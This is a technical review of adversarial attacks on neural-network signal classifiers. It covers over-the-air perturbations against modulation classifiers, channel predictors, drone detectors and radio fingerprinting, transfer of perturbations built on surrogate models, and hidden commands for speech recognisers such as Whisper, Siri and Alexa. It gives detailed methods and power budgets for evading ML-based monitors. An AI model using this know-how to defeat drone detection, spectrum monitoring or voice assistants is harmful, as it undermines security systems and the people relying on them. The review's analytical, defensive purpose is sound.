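For the second classifier, Sandler and colleagues compared the perturbation with two controls of equal power, Gaussian noise and the perturbation with its samples in random order. Neither control substantially lowered accuracy, so the attack's effect came from the arrangement of the samples. At a PSR of −14 dB, the perturbation raised the average bit error rate by less than one percentage point compared with Gaussian noise. The decoder corrected the timing and phase by comparing the received signal with a copy of the transmitted one, which made decoding easier.

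In another test, one radio sent the perturbation while the other both sent and received the ordinary signals through separate antennas. The researchers randomly varied the delay between the perturbation and the ordinary signals. The attack became only moderately less effective, which fits the expectation that a universal perturbation tolerates errors in timing and phase.

A cable joined the two radios' clocks, so the test did not include a frequency error, and Sandler and colleagues left carrier frequency offsets outside the scope of their work. At their carrier frequency of 5 GHz, a difference of two parts per million between the clocks would produce an offset of 10 kHz. If the radios took 10 million samples a second, matching their 10 MHz bandwidth, this offset would rotate the perturbation's phase through a full circle within one 1,024-sample input, enough to cancel its first-order effect.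 The cable therefore removed one of the main obstacles that an attacker with a separate clock would face.

### A channel predictor

*Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that works without a shared clock. The attack system, RAFA (Radio Frequency Attack), has one antenna and no connection to the devices it disrupts. It estimates its channel to the receiver by listening to the receiver's routine broadcasts, since radio waves take the same paths in both directions.

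The hardware test targeted FIRE, a neural network for base stations. A base station with several antennas can aim its signal at a phone if it knows the channel to that phone. In many mobile networks, the two directions use different frequencies, so the phone has to measure the channel and report it, which takes up capacity. FIRE instead predicts the channel from the signals that the phone sends. It takes radio measurements as input, and an attacker faces the same problems of phase and timing as with a monitoring model, although FIRE does not monitor signals in the usual sense.

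Liu and colleagues rebuilt FIRE from its published description and trained it in the 10 by 7 m laboratory where they later attacked it. They used a Wi-Fi router with four antennas as the base station. The router and the attacker stayed in place while the client device moved among 16 positions. The attacker knew FIRE's weights and had samples of its training data.

FIRE's accuracy is also expressed as an SNR, with the error in the predicted channel counted as noise. Without an attack, this SNR was 17.8 dB. RAFA lowered it by about 4.1 dB on average and by 7.2 dB or more in the worst tenth of cases, while Gaussian noise lowered it by about 2 dB. An ordinary universal perturbation, built without allowing for the attacker's channel or timing, did no better than the noise. Liu and colleagues calculated that RAFA would reduce the data rate by 27%, compared with 14% for the ordinary perturbation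 and 13% for noise.

RAFA's perturbation reached the router with 4.7% of the client signal's power, a PSR of about −13 dB. The researchers limited every method to the same peak value, but methods with the same peak can differ in average power. They report average power only for RAFA, so some of its advantage over Gaussian noise may come from higher average power. The ordinary universal perturbation is a better comparison because it comes from a similar optimisation under the same limit.

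The damage to FIRE was also modest by the standards of attacks on classifiers, which can fail more abruptly because a small change near a decision boundary replaces one label with another. FIRE's accuracy fell from 17.8 to 13.7 dB, meaning that its prediction error grew from 1.7% to 4.3% of the channel's power. The perturbation had introduced an error of about 4.7% into the network's input, so the network did not magnify the disturbance. At a PSR of about −11 dB, accuracy fell by 7.6 dB, and the errors were again similar, at about 9% in the input and 10% in the output.

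Most of RAFA's effect came from knowledge of the attacker's channel. When Liu and colleagues left this knowledge out, the attack lost 59.5% of its effect. That loss would reduce the average of 4.1 dB to about 1.6 dB, less than Gaussian noise achieved. Leaving out the allowance for timing and frequency errors reduced the effect by only 7.5%, probably because FIRE's processing corrects them before the data reach the network.

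This dependence limits what the result implies for monitoring, because a monitor may only listen, while a router broadcasts regularly. The attacker also needed about 13 seconds to compute each perturbation on an inexpensive graphics card, and had to start again whenever its channel changed. That was feasible with both the attacker and the router fixed, but would be difficult if either moved.

Further tests on recorded or simulated data varied how much the attacker knew. An attacker without FIRE's weights, using a surrogate trained on other data from the same laboratory, lowered the accuracy by 5.7 dB, only 0.5 dB less than the white-box attack at the same limit. RAFA, which does not know the input in advance, achieved 7.8 dB, compared with 11 dB for an idealised attacker who did.

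### An attack on localisation, partly simulated

Liu and colleagues also attacked DLoc, a network that estimates a device's position indoors from its channels to four access points with 16 antennas in total. They simulated this attack on recordings published by DLoc's developers and transmitted nothing, because measuring true positions in a new building requires a robot that they did not have. They drew the attacker's channel to each access point at random from the recorded channels and assumed the attacker knew it.

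RAFA raised DLoc's median error by 0.71 m, from 1.04 m to 1.75 m, and in 30% of cases the error grew by more than a metre. Gaussian noise and an ordinary universal perturbation added 2 to 8 cm. However, RAFA's perturbation had 52% of the signal's power, a PSR of −3 dB. Liu and colleagues attribute the high power to a single antenna having to influence what 16 others received.

Timing mattered much more for DLoc than for FIRE. Without the allowance for timing and frequency errors, the attack on DLoc lost 73% of its effect. The four access points are in different places, so the perturbation arrives with a different misalignment at each, and one that works at one access point may not work at the others. This agrees with simulations by Kim and colleagues, in which a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on another.

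### Drone detectors

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) reports over-the-air attacks on object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object in an image and give it a label and a confidence score. The images were spectrograms of the 2.4 GHz band, and the objects were bursts of transmission from four DJI drone models. The attacker wanted to hide one drone model while the detector continued to find the others, so that no general failure would alert the operator.

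The researchers trained five detectors, four versions of the widely used YOLO family and an older design called Faster R-CNN. They first added the perturbation directly to recordings at a PSR of −10 dB. They measured average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of transmissions found, across all confidence thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the range across the five detectors when the target was the Mavic 2 Zoom.

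| Condition or attacker's knowledge | Precision for the target drone | Precision for other drones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| White-box: the detector's weights | 0.00 to 0.08 | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Surrogate with the detector's architecture | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Surrogates with all five architectures | 0.23 to 0.54 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
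| Black-box: surrogates with the other four architectures | 0.33 to 0.64 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

White-box attacks made the target almost undetectable, while black-box attacks roughly halved the precision of most detectors. Even the black-box attacker had considerable help, because the surrogate models were trained on a separate part of the same collection of recordings, with the same drones and the same receiver.

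For the over-the-air test, Gazit and colleagues used the perturbation built on surrogates of all five architectures. The attacker did not have the detectors' weights, but each detector had the same architecture as one of the surrogates. A separate transmitter played the perturbation in a loop without synchronising with the drone. The researchers adjusted the transmitter's power to match the level in the earlier tests and placed the drones 3, 5 or 7 m from the receiving antenna. This table gives the percentage of the Mavic 2 Zoom's transmissions that each detector missed without and with the attack.

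| Detector | 3 m | 5 m | 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 1.7 → 100 | 0.9 → 100 | 3.0 → 100 |
| YOLOv8 | 1.0 → 100 | 0.2 → 100 | 1.3 → 99.5 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.7 → 71.5 | 5.2 → 100 | 9.6 → 100 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.4 → 100 | 1.7 → 100 | 3.0 → 100 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.9 → 90.3 | 2.9 → 90.7 | 7.6 → 87.5 |

The detectors missed between 3% and 18% of the other drones' transmissions during the attack, compared with 1% to 15% without it. The largest increase was about 12 percentage points, for YOLOv11 at 5 m. Faster R-CNN missed fewer of the other drones during the attack than before it, which suggests these rates vary by several points between recordings.

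Surprisingly, the attack appears stronger over the air than on recordings, where the same perturbation left an average precision of 0.23 to 0.54. Much of this difference is probably due to the measures used, because the missed-detection rate excludes detections with a confidence below 0.4, whereas average precision includes them. The perturbation may have pushed most detections of the target below 0.4 without eliminating them. In that case, an operator could recover some by lowering the threshold, but this would also cause more false alarms.

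Spectrograms also make the attacker's task easier in one respect. A Fourier transform is linear, so if the signal contributes X to one point of the spectrogram and the perturbation contributes R with a random phase p, the power there is

$$\lvert X+e^{jp}R\rvert^2=\lvert X\rvert^2+\lvert R\rvert^2+2\operatorname{Re}\big(\overline{X}\,e^{jp}R\big).$$

The last term averages to zero over all phases, but |R|² does not depend on the phase. Where the signal is absent, X is close to zero, so the perturbation adds the same brightness whatever its phase. An attacker can therefore reliably draw a pattern in the empty parts of the spectrogram, but not erase the signal. The decibel scale also helps the attacker. If the background noise is 30 dB below the signal, a perturbation 10 dB below the signal is 20 dB above the noise.

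Frequency errors matter little for similar reasons. The receiver took 122.88 million samples a second and computed each column from 1,024 of them, so one pixel covers 120 kHz. At 2.45 GHz, an error of four parts per million is about 10 kHz, or a twelfth of a pixel. In the test on modulation classifiers, an error of the same size could have cancelled the perturbation.

Gazit and colleagues did not transmit Gaussian noise at equal power, so only the tests on recordings show that the shape of the perturbation matters. They say that a PSR of −10 dB combines effective suppression with low detectability, but they did not test whether an observer or a program could notice the perturbation. A pattern bright enough to affect the detector might well be visible in the spectrogram.

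The drones were switched on but idle, at fixed distances in an office, and the target stayed on one known channel. A drone in flight constantly changes its distance and orientation, and many drones hop between frequencies. The hardware test also targeted only the Mavic 2 Zoom. Results on recordings varied much more for the other three drone models. For the Mavic Pro, precision under the same kind of perturbation was 0.23 on YOLOv11 but 0.90 on YOLOv5 and 0.92 on Faster R-CNN, so two of the five detectors still found it reliably.

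### Fingerprinting attacks computed on real recordings

Two recent studies of radio fingerprinting used real transmitters but never transmitted a perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) used 20 devices that communicate over LoRa, a low-power technology for sending small amounts of data over long distances. The researchers recorded the devices in an office over five months, using a software-defined radio two metres away. They trained three types of network to tell ten of the devices apart, and each was more than 92% accurate on different days.

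The networks took as input a spectrogram processed to cancel the effects of the channel. The researchers added the perturbation directly to that image, so their PSR values measure changes to the image, not the power a transmitter would need. At a PSR of −30 dB, projected gradient descent with full knowledge of the network cut the convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. Making the network assign packets to one chosen device took a stronger perturbation. It assigned 21% of packets to that device at −30 dB, 72% at −25 dB, and nearly all at −5 dB.

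Universal perturbations never succeeded on more than about 90% of packets, however strong they were, because a strong one made the network label every packet as coming from the same device. The ten devices sent equal numbers of packets, so a tenth of those labels were correct. Such a perturbation may be of little use to an attacker who wants to impersonate a particular device, because the perturbation determines which device the network predicts.

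The researchers then imposed some of the limits a real attacker would face. The networks identify a LoRa device from the opening of its packet, where a waveform lasting about a millisecond repeats eight times. The researchers assumed that the attacker would spend the first two repetitions detecting the packet and up to another millisecond responding, so the perturbation covered between 63% and 75% of the opening. It worked less well than one that covered the whole opening, but better than one that started at a random time, and extra power could make up most of the loss.

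In the most demanding test, the attacker trained a surrogate on ten devices and attacked a different type of network trained on the other ten. At a PSR of −18 dB, the network mislabeled about 81% of packets, compared with less than 1% under Gaussian noise of the same power. The success rate was stable from day to day. However, the delay existed only in software, and the perturbation never passed through a channel or the processing that produces the image. That processing is not a simple sum, so a waveform transmitted on top of the signal may not change the image as intended.

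Papangelo, Pistilli and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Image-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (2024), used seven software-defined radios of the same model, one as the receiver and six as transmitters. Coaxial cable connected the receiver to one transmitter at a time, so even the ordinary signals did not travel through the air. The researchers chose cable to represent a worst case, in which the attacker controls the channel completely. They divided the I/Q plane into 224 by 224 tiles and counted how many of 100,000 received samples fell in each. The counts formed an image, which they gave to a standard image classifier. Without an attack, the classifier identified every image correctly.

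Both of their attacks produced altered images, not signals. In the first, a generative network made images meant to pass for a particular transmitter. Accuracy fell below 32% for three of the transmitters and dropped by no more than 18 percentage points for the other three. The researchers attribute the difference to how much each transmitter's samples vary over time, because more variation teaches the classifier to accept a wider range of images as genuine.

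The second attack changed each pixel by a whole number, up to 5 in either direction. At full strength, it succeeded at least 79% of the time against three transmitters but had limited effect on the rest. One transmitter was vulnerable even to changes of 1. The researchers call the attack the fast gradient sign method but describe the changes as random integers. If that description is accurate, the test measured sensitivity to image noise more than sensitivity to a calculated perturbation.

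Turning such an image into a transmission would be difficult. By the researchers' criterion, each sample has to land within half a tile of its intended position. If the tiles cover a range centred on zero, half a tile is 1/224 of the largest I or Q value, or about −47 dB relative to it. Papangelo and colleagues correctly argue that this is easier than controlling raw samples exactly, but ordinary receiver noise is often stronger than −47 dB. They leave testing with controlled transmissions to future work.

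### Attacks on learned communication links

Hardware tests have also covered neural networks that transmit data instead of monitoring signals. In *Magmaw*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked links in which one neural network turns images, video, speech or text directly into radio symbols and another reconstructs them. The attacker trained surrogate models on public data and knew only the statistical distribution of its own channel, which is less than RAFA requires. In tests with software-defined radios, perturbations limited to a PSR between −20 and −10 dB reduced a standard measure of picture quality by up to about 8 dB. These results are weak evidence about classifiers of ordinary signals, because the receiver in these links has to reconstruct the content, and any error in the symbols can spoil it.

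### How the hardware tests compare

Each experiment that bears on monitoring gave the attacker at least one advantage that would be hard to obtain in the field.

| Study | Model attacked | What the attacker transmitted | Main advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restuccia and colleagues | Fingerprinting of five radios | Its own signal, altered to imitate another radio | Access to the classifier's scores |
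| Sandler and colleagues | Modulation classifiers | A perturbed signal, or a perturbation from a second radio | The classifiers' weights and a shared clock |
| Liu and colleagues | Channel prediction | A perturbation from a second radio | The network's weights and a receiver that broadcasts |
| Gazit and colleagues | Drone detection | A perturbation from a second radio | Surrogates of the same designs, trained on the same drones |

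The researchers could also set the perturbation's strength at the receiver. Outside the laboratory, that strength depends on where the devices are. In open space, with similar antennas, a sender of power P_s at distance d_s and an attacker of power P_a at distance d_a give

$$\mathrm{PSR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_a}{P_s}+20\log_{10}\frac{d_s}{d_a}.$$

An attacker ten times as far from the monitor as the sender needs 100 times the power to reach the same PSR as an attacker at the sender's distance. If the attacker transmits from beside the sender, or from a second transmitter on the same drone, the distances are equal and the PSR stays the same at any range.

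Noise would still become a problem at longer range, because the signal and the perturbation both weaken while the receiver's noise does not. Sandler and colleagues simulated this by adding noise after the perturbation. Attacks computed separately for each signal still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation, but universal perturbations became no more effective than the noise alone as the noise grew. The hardware tests that sent the perturbation from a separate transmitter all used universal perturbations, and all placed the ordinary signal's transmitter within about 10 m of the receiver.

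The papers also make competing claims to be first. Restuccia and colleagues claim the first experimental results in this field on a software-defined radio testbed, and Sandler and colleagues claim to be the first to broadcast such attacks over a real channel. The two groups could easily have been unaware of each other's work, since the journal received Restuccia and colleagues' paper in February 2022, the same month Sandler and colleagues released theirs. Restuccia and colleagues made radios imitate one another, while Sandler and colleagues disguised modulations and checked that the message could still be decoded.

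Both claims may be too broad. Gazit and colleagues list an earlier physical experiment, *Targeted Adversarial Examples against RF Deep Classifiers* (2019) by Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and Morman, which attacked a modulation classifier with a perturbation computed for each signal. Papangelo and colleagues say *RFAL* (2020) tested attacks from a generative network on a real fingerprinting deployment.

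The 2023 claim that RAFA was the first hardware attack on a machine-learning wireless system is therefore wrong if taken literally. Among the experiments compared here, it was the first in which a separate transmitter worked without a shared clock and compensated for a channel it had estimated itself. *Implementation of Real-Time Adversarial Attacks on DNN-based Modulation Classifier* (Shtaiwi, Hussein and colleagues, 2023) reports what Gazit and colleagues describe as another physical test of a universal perturbation.

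Gazit and colleagues make the narrower claim that theirs is the first physical attack on detectors that find drones in spectrograms, and none of the earlier experiments contradicts it. But they also describe over-the-air tests of attacks on fingerprinting as unexplored, although the FIRNet experiment had included such a test three years earlier.

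## Does a perturbation built on one model work on another?

An attacker who cannot obtain a monitor's weights or query it has to build the perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the monitor. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) traces such attacks to an early demonstration against online machine-learning services, whose answers can be used to label the surrogate's training data.

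### Why transfer happens

The usual explanation for transfer in computer vision is that models trained for the same task on similar data rely on similar features, so a change that disturbs a feature in one model also disturbs it in others. The overview *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) therefore predicts transfer when two models extract similar features and their training data overlap.

Gradients make the idea more precise. Suppose a perturbation of length ε points along the surrogate's gradient g_s. If the target's loss is close to linear, it changes by

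$$\Delta L_t\approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_t\cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert_2}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert_2\cos\alpha,$$

where g_t is the target's gradient at the same input and α is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's weights would get the full ε‖g_t‖₂, so using a surrogate costs −20 log₁₀(cos α) decibels of extra power. At a cosine of 0.25 the gradients are 76° apart and the cost is 12 dB. But white noise would need 24 dB more than the white-box attack if the input had 256 numbers. A perturbation can thus be much weaker than a white-box attack and still far better than noise.

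Vision researchers have found ways to make perturbations transfer better between models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reviews evidence that building a perturbation against several models helps, while refining it over many steps on one model tends to overfit it to that model's peculiarities. Randomly resizing or padding the image at each step reduces this overfitting.

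A simple model shows what extra surrogates can contribute. Let each model's gradient have length one and consist of a part common to all models and a private part, with the private parts at right angles to one another. If the common part accounts for a share ρ of the squared length, the average gradient of K surrogates makes an angle with the target's gradient given by

$$\cos\alpha=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/K}}.$$

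With ρ = 0.25, the cosine is 0.25 for one surrogate and 0.38 for four, which saves 3.6 dB. The cosine cannot exceed 0.5, because surrogates give no information about the part private to the target. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) applies the idea to radio links with neural-network receivers, using an evolutionary search to improve perturbations against several surrogate decoders at once.

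### Surrogates with a different design

Early radio studies reported that transfer was easy. Sadeghi and Larsson built a perturbation on a fully connected surrogate, and it did nearly as much damage to VT-CNN2 as a white-box one. *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) reports a 60% performance drop for both a convolutional classifier and an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward as it processes a signal. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019), examples built on a neural network also fooled conventional machine-learning classifiers.

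Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, tested attackers with progressively less knowledge. They trained recurrent and convolutional networks to distinguish simulated Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals at an SNR of 15 dB, and also attacked VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a. The table shows the accuracy of a recurrent protocol classifier under the fast gradient sign method at a PSR of about −12 dB. The classifier was about 91% accurate without an attack, and guessing among the three protocols would give 33%.

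| How the surrogate differs from the target | Recurrent protocol classifier | VT-CNN2 |
|---|---|---|
| No difference (white-box) | 13% accuracy | Strongest attack |
| Random seed | 20% accuracy | Close to white-box |
| Sizes of individual layers | Weaker than with a different seed | Close to white-box |
| Number of layers | Weaker than with a different seed | Clearly weaker |
| Type of network, convolutional or recurrent | 48% accuracy | Weaker, but stronger than noise |

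An attack built on a surrogate of the wrong type thus lost much of its effect, but far from all of it. Using the right layers in the surrogate mattered more for attacking the convolutional protocol classifier than the recurrent one, so the loss from a given mismatch varies with the target.

Transfer also depended on the choice of attack. DeepFool, which stops just across the decision boundary, was stronger than the sign method when the attacker had the target's own weights, cutting accuracy to 8%. When the surrogate had different layers or was a different type of network, DeepFool used more power than the sign method and did less damage. The two models have different boundaries, so a perturbation that stops just past the surrogate's may not cross the target's. The bisection method that Sadeghi and Larsson use to find the least power needed has the same weakness when the attacker runs it on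 a surrogate.

Perturbations transfer more easily between similar designs. In their work on compact transformers, Zhang and colleagues attacked one transformer with perturbations built on two others, which had different numbers of layers and cut the recording into pieces of different sizes. The perturbations transferred well.

In *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021) found that transfer varied substantially between fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and mixed networks, a less favourable result for the attacker. Their defence combines several of these designs so that one perturbation is unlikely to fool them all. This finding is compatible with the 2024 results, because an attack that loses half its effect may seem successful when compared with noise but unsuccessful when compared with a white-box attack.

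### Raw samples against frequency data

Sahay and colleagues also trained each design twice, once on I/Q samples and once on the signal's Fourier transform. Perturbations built for one input type did not transfer directly to networks trained on the other.

The failure suggests that networks learn different features from the same information when it is in a different form. The Fourier transform itself cannot be the obstacle. It loses no information, because the researchers kept both the real and the imaginary part of each frequency value, and it preserves the PSR, because it scales the energy of the signal and the perturbation equally. If the two networks had learned the same function of the signal, their gradients would match after the transform, and the perturbation would work on both.

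A perturbation built on raw samples should be harder still to transfer to a model that uses spectrograms, because a spectrogram discards phase. Where the signal is strong, a weak perturbation noticeably changes the spectrogram's brightness only through the component in phase with the signal or directly opposed to it. The component at 90° shifts the signal's phase, which may affect a raw-sample network but hardly changes the spectrogram. If the perturbation's power is split evenly between the two components, half of it is wasted, a 3 dB loss in addition to any caused by differences between the networks.

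### Surrogates with different training data

An attacker who trains a surrogate on intercepted signals receives them at a different location from the monitor. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated this for spectrum sensing. A radio listens to stretches of 16 I/Q samples and transmits only when its classifier finds the channel free. The attacker listens to the same licensed user from another position and labels its recordings by observing when the radio transmits. The attacker then tries to make the radio's classifier mistake a busy channel for a free one.

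The attack became much weaker when the attacker's training signals had passed through a channel with different statistics, even though the attacker knew its exact channel to the radio, had correct labels and, in the main tests, knew the exact signal that the radio received. The task may exaggerate the problem, because power is a main clue for telling a signal from noise, and halving the distance to the licensed user in the simulation raises the received power by about 16 dB. Every recording in RML2016.10a has the same energy, so a modulation classifier trained on it cannot use power as a clue. Training the surrogate at the wrong distance should therefore weaken an attack on such a classifier less.

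Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found a smaller effect when they gave the surrogate different training data. The attack on the convolutional protocol classifier was about as strong as with a surrogate that differed only in its random seed. But their channels added only noise, with no fading or reflections. Successive recordings in their protocol data also shared 511 of their 512 samples. If each protocol's 5,000 recordings came from a single waveform, they covered only about 5,500 different samples, so the two models had little opportunity to learn different things.

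The LoRa device fingerprinting study changed the classes the most, and its perturbation still transferred between models trained to identify entirely different devices. Both models had to rely on the same kinds of hardware imperfection, and the attacker only had to cause a misidentification. A perturbation meant to imitate a particular device could not transfer this way, because the surrogate would have to be trained on that device.

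In much of this research, the attacker had the target's dataset. Sadeghi and Larsson trained the surrogate and the target on the same data. So did Sahay and colleagues, and so did Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler in all but one of their limited-knowledge tests. The RAFA and drone-detector studies used separate recordings, but these came from the same laboratory or the same receiver, which also favoured the attacker in their black-box tests. Only the simulations used surrogates trained on signals that the attacker collected with its own receiver, in its own location.

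### The dispute in speech recognition

Results from speech recognition give reason to doubt that transfer is a general property of neural networks. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested transfer under conditions that should have been ideal. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, a recurrent speech-to-text network, on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. They chose 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them so that one copy would output a chosen phrase such as "open the door".

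This produced 17,243 altered recordings that worked on the copy used to build them. None made another copy output the chosen phrase or even include it among its ten most likely transcriptions. Training further copies with the same seed made no difference. Projected gradient descent produced 239,968 more altered recordings, and again none transferred.

Transfer did occur when the researchers targeted the model's second most likely transcription, which is an easier goal than an unrelated phrase. 6.5% of these recordings transferred with little distortion, and 40% with more. The stronger perturbations pushed the recordings further past the surrogate's decision boundary, which is consistent with DeepFool's poor transfer between radio classifiers.

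Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failures to graphics processors, which do not always perform operations in the same order, so two training runs with identical settings produce different models. This is a weak explanation for a difference between speech and vision, since image classifiers are trained on the same hardware. Radio classifiers are too, and changing their random seed made the attack only slightly less effective.

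In a second survey with the short title *SoK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue instead that the earlier perturbations failed to transfer because they had overfitted to a single copy of DeepSpeech. They used the same basic attack, but added random noise during the optimisation and confined the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. Five of their ten commands transferred to other systems, including Microsoft's commercial service. Of 141 altered recordings for "where is my car", 140 worked on two later versions of DeepSpeech and 120 on Microsoft's API.

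The results varied greatly between phrases. "Turn off the light" transferred to Microsoft's interface in 87 of 92 cases but never to the later versions of DeepSpeech, so similarity between models was a poor guide to success. The researchers counted a success if the phrase appeared among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcriptions or Microsoft's five. This lenient rule cannot explain the whole disagreement with the 2020 experiment, which also checked the top ten and found nothing. Loudness may explain more of it, since the perturbations had a PSR between about −12 and −4 dB, strong enough to contain a good deal of recognisable speech.

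Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, designed an attack to transfer to speech recognisers without querying them. It mixes a synthetic voice speaking the command into a song, at the lowest volume that four surrogate models still recognise, and then refines the result. The surrogates include both convolutional networks and transformers. For each surrogate in turn, the algorithm averages gradients taken at the current perturbation and at the versions already adjusted for the preceding surrogates, so that the perturbation isn't adjusted for one model in isolation from the others.

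All ten test commands worked on four online services at an average PSR of −22 dB, without any queries during construction. They also worked on Siri and Alexa at about −16 dB when played from a loudspeaker near the device in a quiet office. A command counted as a success if at least one of its altered recordings worked. In the device test, an average of 6.6 out of ten recordings per command worked. With one surrogate instead of four, the attack succeeded 81% of the time and needed 5.35 dB more power.

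An 81% success rate with one surrogate suggests that much of the attack's effect comes from the spoken command. Listeners with headphones reported background speech in 46% of cases, and after hearing the recordings twice they could write down 23% of the commands. More accurate recognisers also tended to be easier to fool. If the perturbation contains a faint version of the real command, a better recogniser should be more likely to detect it. Part of this transfer therefore comes from models correctly recognising the command rather than from errors they share.

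### From a public model to a private one

Many organisations fine-tune a published speech model, training it a little further on their own data. The 2020 survey had suggested that perturbations might still transfer after fine-tuning, because it changes a model's decision boundaries only slightly. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on four large models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, fine-tuned separately for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic.

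The attacker had only the public model and wanted any wrong transcription. At a PSR of −27 dB or less, the attack raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. For the medium-sized Whisper model in Polish, the same perturbations produced an error rate of 118% on the public version and 87% on the fine-tuned one. Models fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of speech were still vulnerable.

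The paper's defence follows from the first-order formula for transfer. During fine-tuning, the defender computes perturbations on the public model and trains the private model to resist them, which makes it less sensitive along the public model's gradient. Together with two other measures, this reduced the average error rate under attack to 27.8%. But an attacker who knows the procedure can fine-tune a surrogate in the same way. Against the Polish Whisper model, perturbations built on such a surrogate raised the error rate from 24% to 44%, so the defence had removed only one of the weaknesses the models shared.

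### Which explanations apply to radio?

Much of the disagreement over speech comes from differences in the attacker's goal. The 2020 experiment counted only an exact phrase as a success, while *TransferBreaker* counts any error. A radio attacker trying to evade a classifier also needs only an error, and any of ten wrong modulations will do. Impersonating a specific device is closer to the exact-phrase goal, although forcing one label out of ten is still far easier than producing a whole sentence.

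An attack that makes a speech model output a chosen phrase is hard to transfer to another model because every word has to come out right. Modulation and fingerprinting models don't present this obstacle because they give one label per recording. Long outputs also don't protect a speech model from an attacker who only wants to cause errors. Whisper, for example, writes its transcriptions piece by piece and is still vulnerable to such attacks.

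Abdullah and colleagues point out that recurrent processing makes gradients harder to compute, because the attacker must trace the effect of each change through every later time step. That makes a perturbation harder to build, but it does not explain why a successful one should fail on a copy of the same network. In radio, perturbations have transferred to recurrent classifiers, including from one recurrent classifier to another. Transfer weakened more when the surrogate was convolutional and the target recurrent, or the reverse.

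Speech systems also pass sound through fixed processing steps before it reaches the network. These steps cannot explain the failures among the copies of DeepSpeech, which all used the same ones. They can matter when the surrogate and the target process signals differently, which may make transfer harder for radio than for speech. One radio monitor may use raw samples and another a spectrogram, and each may filter or equalise the signal differently. The 2020 survey notes that attacks on the processing steps themselves transfer well between speech systems because many systems share those steps.

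Perturbations overfit to the surrogate model in radio as much as in speech. The remedies are to allow for noise and distortion while building the perturbation, use several different surrogates, and use more power than fooling the surrogate requires. All three make the perturbation less dependent on one model, but using more power also makes it easier to detect.

### When to expect transfer

Transfer is most likely when the target is a fine-tuned version of a model the attacker has. If makers of radio monitors start building on published networks, keeping the final weights secret may give them little protection. Transfer is also likely between separately trained classifiers that take the same form of input and learned from similar signals, provided that the attacker will accept any wrong label and the perturbation has more than the minimum power needed to cause an error.

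Each departure from these conditions weakens the attack, and an attack on a passive monitor can involve several at once. The attacker would have to collect training signals through a different channel, guess the form of the monitor's input, and perhaps aim for one particular label, all without seeing whether the perturbation worked. None of the radio experiments described here combined all of these difficulties, so an attack on an unfamiliar monitor would probably succeed less often than the attacks in those experiments.

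## What has been shown for sound, radar, medical and industrial signals?

Neural networks also monitor speech, radar echoes, heartbeats, brain activity and industrial plants. Gradient attacks work on all of these in principle, because every signal reaches the model as a list of numbers. The signals differ mainly in how an attacker could change those numbers. Anyone near a microphone can play a sound, but a heart trace travels along a wire from the patient's chest, and a water plant's sensor readings arrive over a network.

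### Sound

Speech recognisers turn speech into text for voice assistants, meeting transcripts and telephone surveillance. Related systems check whether a voice belongs to a particular person. An attacker can alter a recording before the system receives it, or play an altered recording near the microphone.

The best-known early attack is Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). They altered recordings so that DeepSpeech transcribed them as any phrase they chose. In the general form that Abdullah and colleagues give, such an attack solves

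$$\min_r\ \ell\big(f(x+r),\,t\big)+c\,\lVert r\rVert,$$

where t is the phrase the attacker wants, ℓ measures how far the model's output is from it, and c sets the penalty for a large perturbation. The way speech models produce text gives the attacker some freedom. For each frame of about 20 milliseconds, the network scores every character, and a decoder then finds the likeliest words. For the word "lock", the network might produce "llo-ockk" or "ll-ok-kk", so the attacker doesn't have to fix the exact moment at which each letter occurs.

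Carlini and Wagner gave the altered files directly to the model, and their perturbations did not survive being played through a loudspeaker.

People listen to sound, so audibility constrains attacks on audio, as visibility does for images. Abdullah and colleagues note that a sound needs about eight times the intensity, or 9 dB more, to seem twice as loud. By that rule, a perturbation at a PSR of −20 dB, played alone, would seem about a fifth as loud as the speech. The speech masks part of it, and the ear is more sensitive at some frequencies than others, so the PSR is only a rough guide to what a listener will notice.

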